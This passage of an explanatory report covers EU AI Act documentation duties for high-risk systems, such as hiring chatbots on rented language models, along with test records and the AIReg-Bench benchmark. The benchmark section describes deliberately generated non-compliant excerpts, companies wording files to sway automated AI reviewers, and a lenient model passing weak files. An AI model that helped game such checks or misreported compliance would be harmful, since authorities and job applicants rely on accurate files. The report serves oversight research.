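Annex IV, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out the minimum contents in nine points. Several require reasons as well as results. Under point 2(b), the provider must document the trade-offs it made, so a bank that kept a scoring formula with 85% accuracy instead of one that handles missing data better would have to record that choice. Under point 4, the provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system. This is close to the recorded reasons Paul and Nandy want, although point 4 does not mention thresholds.

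Point 7 requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider has applied. A provider that has applied none must describe its own solutions in detail. Since the only standard cited so far for high-risk systems covers quality management, every provider would currently have to describe its own solutions for robustness and bias.

Point 2(g) requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Read literally, "all" includes reports on versions that failed. A provider that tested ten versions of a chatbot and released only the last would have to keep the reports on all ten. This makes it harder to hide that the provider repeated a test until a version passed, although an authority might not notice a missing report.

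The table compares what a bank could write about its own credit score with what the provider of a hiring chatbot could write if it rents the language model from another company.

| Annex IV item | Credit score | Hiring chatbot | What the chatbot's provider may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version, 1(a) | Scores applications for consumer loans | Interviews and ranks applicants for office jobs | Whether the developer has changed the model without renaming it |
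| Use of other companies' pre-trained systems, 2(a) | None | Which model it rents, and how it combines the model with instructions, filters and documents | Little, because the item asks how the provider used the model and not how the developer built it |
| Training data, 2(d) | Where the past loans come from, and how the bank labelled and cleaned them | The source of any examples used for fine-tuning | Nearly everything about the data behind the model |
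| Test procedures and robustness metrics, 2(g) | Accuracy on clean and disturbed applications | How often spelling mistakes change the shortlist | Whether the developer trained the model on similar test questions |
| Potentially discriminatory impacts, 2(g) | Approval and error rates by group | Shortlisting rates by group, and results for paired applicants | The results of the developer's own bias tests |
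| Signed test reports, 2(g) | Reports signed by the bank's staff | Reports on the finished chatbot signed by the provider's staff | Who at the developer takes responsibility for tests of the model |
| Accuracy by group and known limits, 3 | 84% for group A, 86% for group B | Agreement with experienced recruiters, by group | Conditions in which the developer has seen the model fail |

The chatbot's provider can fill in most of the test items, because it can test the finished product itself. However, test interviews do not reveal what training data the developer collected or how it filtered them.

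Annex IV leaves some room for such gaps. It requires the listed information "as applicable to the relevant AI system" and descriptions of training data only "where relevant". But a provider can rely on those words only if it is not responsible for the data under the Act.

Small companies may present the same information more briefly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The Commission must create a shorter form for this, but a start-up still needs the facts to complete it. The Commission can also amend Annex IV as technology changes, under Article 11(3) of the Act, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

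### What the model's developer must disclose

Article 53(1)(d) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work, but it need not cover how the data represent different ethnic groups or how many job adverts in them describe managers as men. The provider of a hiring chatbot could learn from it that the model's training data include web pages and books, but would learn little about bias in those data.

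Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's developer to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected and prepared them. It does not include test results or methods for detecting bias. Those belong in a separate file under Article 53(1)(a), which the developer has to show only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request.

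A chatbot's provider could argue that Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to the robustness results, even though Annex XII doesn't list them, because it needs them to comply with Article 15. The developer could reply that the provider can test its own chatbot, and that the same provision protects trade secrets. Both arguments are reasonable, and the answer may depend on the result, since a provider can measure the effect of spelling mistakes itself but can't reconstruct a bias the developer found in the training data.

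The exemption for free and open-source models without systemic risk also covers the Article 53(1)(b) information, though not the public summary. A chatbot provider using such a model can examine its weights but may get less documentation than it would with a closed model.

Paul and Nandy conclude from this division of duties that a company building on somebody else's model should check that the public summary exists and document only the layers it controls, which are the fine-tuning data, any data used to adjust the model's behaviour, and the retrieval corpus. This is a sensible way to organise the file, but the file may still be insufficient, because the existence of a summary is weak evidence that the data it describes are suitable for hiring decisions.

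### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is potentially the strongest of these provisions. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added AI models by name to the list of supplies it covers and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty applies from the same date as the other high-risk rules.

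The article does not specify what the agreement must cover. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes lists of information that a supplier could disclose for individual duties. The list for Article 15 includes how performance varies between inputs and over time, what makes it deteriorate, and how the supplier tested it. The list for Article 10 includes known gaps in the data, the steps taken to correct bias, and the results of bias assessments, with separate information for training, validation and testing data.

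In his view, a supplier may refuse requests that aren't needed to meet a specific legal duty, and a provider may ask for more when an input has a greater effect on the system's risks. By that standard, the hiring chatbot's provider could ask its model's developer for a great deal, because the model writes nearly every question and assesses nearly every answer. It could ask much less of the company that supplies the video window.

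Confidentiality is the first practical obstacle. Performance data can be commercially sensitive, and a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, sharing more sensitive ones under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive to an authority or a trusted third party. For example, a contract can allow an auditor to inspect the developer's bias tests and confirm the results to the chatbot's provider without handing over the data. Giving the information to an authority instead of the provider is harder to justify, because Article 25(4) covers only the supplier's obligations to the provider.

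The chatbot's provider may also have no contract with the company that has the information. If it rents the model through a cloud company, it has an agreement with the cloud company but perhaps none with the developer. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, with the provider asking the cloud company and the cloud company asking the developer. This is more practical than making a start-up identify and negotiate with every supplier, but he concedes that Article 25(4) largely does not cover agreements further up the chain. The cloud company could therefore have to give the provider information that the developer never promised to give the cloud company. The operator of an online search service that the chatbot consults during an interview may not even know that the service is part of a high-risk system.

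Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. This would protect a small toolmaker whose software ends up in a hiring product by chance. It would also suit large suppliers such as Microsoft, which gave support or input to the paper's series. A developer facing a possible fine and many questions from a small customer may find it easiest to forbid use in recruitment altogether. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw if their duties seem uncertain or excessive.

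### Chatbots built only by writing instructions

Suppose the hiring chatbot's provider rents a model, writes instructions and adds a corpus of job descriptions, but does no training itself. For "high-risk AI systems not using techniques involving the training of AI models", Article 10(6) limits the data duties to the testing data. Whether the chatbot is such a system depends on whether the model developer's training counts or only the provider's own.

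On one reading, Article 10(6) covers only the provider's own work, so the provider must check its test interviews for bias but need not examine the data used to train the model. The provision begins with the words "For the development of", and this provider developed its chatbot by writing rather than by training a model. The provider also cannot examine or correct data it has never seen, and the Act already regulates the model's developer separately.

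The other reading covers the whole system, including the language model. Because the model was trained, the chatbot uses "techniques involving the training of AI models", whoever did the training. Article 10(6) would still have a purpose on this reading, because the Act also covers software that follows rules written by people. A list that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 expressly includes "symbolic AI and expert systems".

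Oddly, the provider-based reading would let a company avoid the harder part of Article 10 by buying a trained model instead of training one. A bank that trains a small model on its own loans must examine those loans for bias. A competitor that uses a rented language model to assess the same applicants would have no training data to examine, although the model learned from a vast amount of text that the competitor knows almost nothing about.

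Under the system-based reading, the provider would have to show that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative of job applicants. Few providers could do this, because they would need detailed information from the developer that Article 53 does not guarantee. A strict reading of Article 10 might therefore rule out most hiring chatbots built on rented models.

The system-based reading fits the wording better, but providers can more realistically comply with the provider-based one. A court could reduce the conflict by applying Article 10 to the model's training data but accepting indirect evidence, such as the information obtained under Article 25(4) together with thorough bias tests of the finished chatbot. Article 10(2) leaves some room for this because it requires data practices "appropriate for the intended purpose". When the legislators replaced Article 10(6) in 2026, they changed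 only its cross-references and left the conflict unresolved. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announces separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could resolve it.

The disagreement concerns only the developer's data. On either reading, test interviews are testing data and must represent the people who will apply. If the provider fine-tunes the model, the examples it uses are training data, even if there are only a few hundred. Documents in the retrieval corpus are not training data, because Article 3(29) defines training data as data used for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", and searching a document does not change any parameters.

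That leaves a gap in Article 10. Mittelstadt describes a CV-screening system that learns from past data to mark applicants down for career breaks, which disadvantages people who took parental leave. A single sentence in a scoring guide in the hiring chatbot's corpus could have the same effect without any training. The provider would have to find that sentence through risk management under Article 9 and tests of the chatbot's output.

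### A test record that others can check

Rerunning the bank's scoring formula on its stored test applications will produce the same scores. A chatbot's pass rate depends on many more factors, so its provider has to record more for a later reader to understand the rate.

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the test | The developer may have changed the model behind the same name |
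| Full instructions, filters and tools | Nobody can tell whether an added sentence caused a change in the rankings |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature, and the number of repeats | Ordinary variation may look like a fault or an improvement |
| Version of the corpus, and the passages retrieved for each answer | The same question may have drawn on different documents |
| Test prompts, or the facts and script for each simulated applicant | Another tester cannot hold a comparable interview |
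| Judging method, including the judging model's version and instructions and any checks by people | A stricter judge may look like a worse chatbot |
| Raw answers and the mark given to each | Nobody can mark the test again |

Paul and Nandy cover the corpus most thoroughly. They fingerprint the documents and record which embedding model the search uses (the model that turns text into numbers so that a program can compare passages). For each request, they log enough of the retrieved material to reconstruct what the language model received.

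Raw answers are particularly useful when something other than the chatbot has changed between tests. Suppose a chatbot passes 96% of its test interviews in March and 91% in June, but the provider replaced the judging model in between. The provider has the new judge mark the stored answers from March, and they score 92%. The stricter judge therefore accounts for four points of the drop, and the chatbot for only one. If the provider had kept only the two pass rates, it might have spent weeks looking for a problem in the chatbot that explained all five points.

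The recorded answers may also outlast the chatbot. Developers often retire hosted models within a few years, while the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten. An authority that investigates in year six may be unable to repeat the test, but it can still read the answers and decide whether the marks were fair.

Keeping everything creates a privacy problem if the test used real applicants' messages, because the transcripts may contain health details or other personal data that the provider should not store for a decade. Using invented applicants avoids most of this problem. A provider that bases its prompts on real messages can remove the identifying details first and keep only the altered version.

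### Whether language models can check the files

A complete file for one chatbot could contain thousands of transcripts, and an authority may supervise hundreds of systems. AIReg-Bench, a benchmark by Marino and colleagues, tests whether a language model could review some of this material, using invented excerpts of technical documentation that legal experts rated.

Almost no real AI Act files are public, so the team generated excerpts with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini in three steps. The model first described a system for one of eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Given one article of the Act, it then planned whether and how the system should breach it. Finally, it wrote an excerpt that followed the plan in the style of a provider trying to show compliance. The team steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

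Six law students, graduates and lawyers rated the excerpts, with three raters for each. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. They also scored how realistic each excerpt was, and the median was 4. They agreed only moderately on compliance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.65. It would have been 0.79 without one unusually strict and one unusually lenient rater. For an excerpt on risk management in credit scoring, one expert gave the lowest possible score and the other two gave the highest.

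Ten language models then scored the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared their scores with the experts' median using a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.86, and its scores were more than one point from the median on only seven of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini did worst, with 0.62, scoring 54% of excerpts too generously and 2% too strictly. Prompting GPT-4o to score harshly made its scores less generous, but they then matched the experts' less well on every other measure.

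These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The results support using a good model for a first reading, to flag weak passages for an official. They do not show that the model is more reliable than an expert, because it was compared with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual errors. An authority should choose its model carefully, because one as lenient as o3 mini would tend to pass the files that most need attention.

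A bigger limitation is that the models judged only what the excerpts described. If a provider falsely wrote that it had tested 500 interviews in four languages, a model given only this description could not detect the falsehood. Marino and colleagues also warn that companies might word their files to get a favourable result from an automated reader. An authority can guard against both problems by giving the model the raw answers too, having it compare them with the reported pass rate, and repeating part of the test. Each excerpt also concerned a single article, so the benchmark does not test whether a model would detect a contradiction between distant parts of a long file.

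### Who may see the file

The technical documentation is not public. An employer that uses the hiring chatbot receives the instructions for use, and a rejected applicant may be entitled to the employer's explanation of the decision, but neither has a general right to see the documentation.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation from the provider. Under Article 74(12), they can also get full access to the training, validation and testing data used to develop the system, where they need it for their work. The bank could hand over records of its past loans, while the chatbot's provider could hand over its test interviews but not the training data for a model it rents. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which can enforce access to that information and must pass on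 what it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority may therefore learn facts about the model that the chatbot's provider needed for its own documentation and could not get.

Equality bodies, the public institutions that help people enforce their rights against discrimination, have a separate right under Article 77 to obtain documents created under the Act if they need them for their mandate. The European Parliament and Council clarified the procedure in 2026. An equality body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer. The documents must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format. Equality bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

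Mittelstadt advises checking where the data came from and how the provider decided which biases were unwanted, since a provider can overlook combinations of attributes. For a chatbot, the review should also cover whether the tests used realistic conversations in the languages applicants speak. The "bias profile" in the draft standard would show which groups the provider considered.

If the file is not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. This power is especially useful for chatbots built on rented models, because their files are likely to have gaps. For example, the authority can send the chatbot 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the shortlists, without needing the model's training data. If the authority finds that the chatbot breaks the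 rules, it can require the provider to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days.
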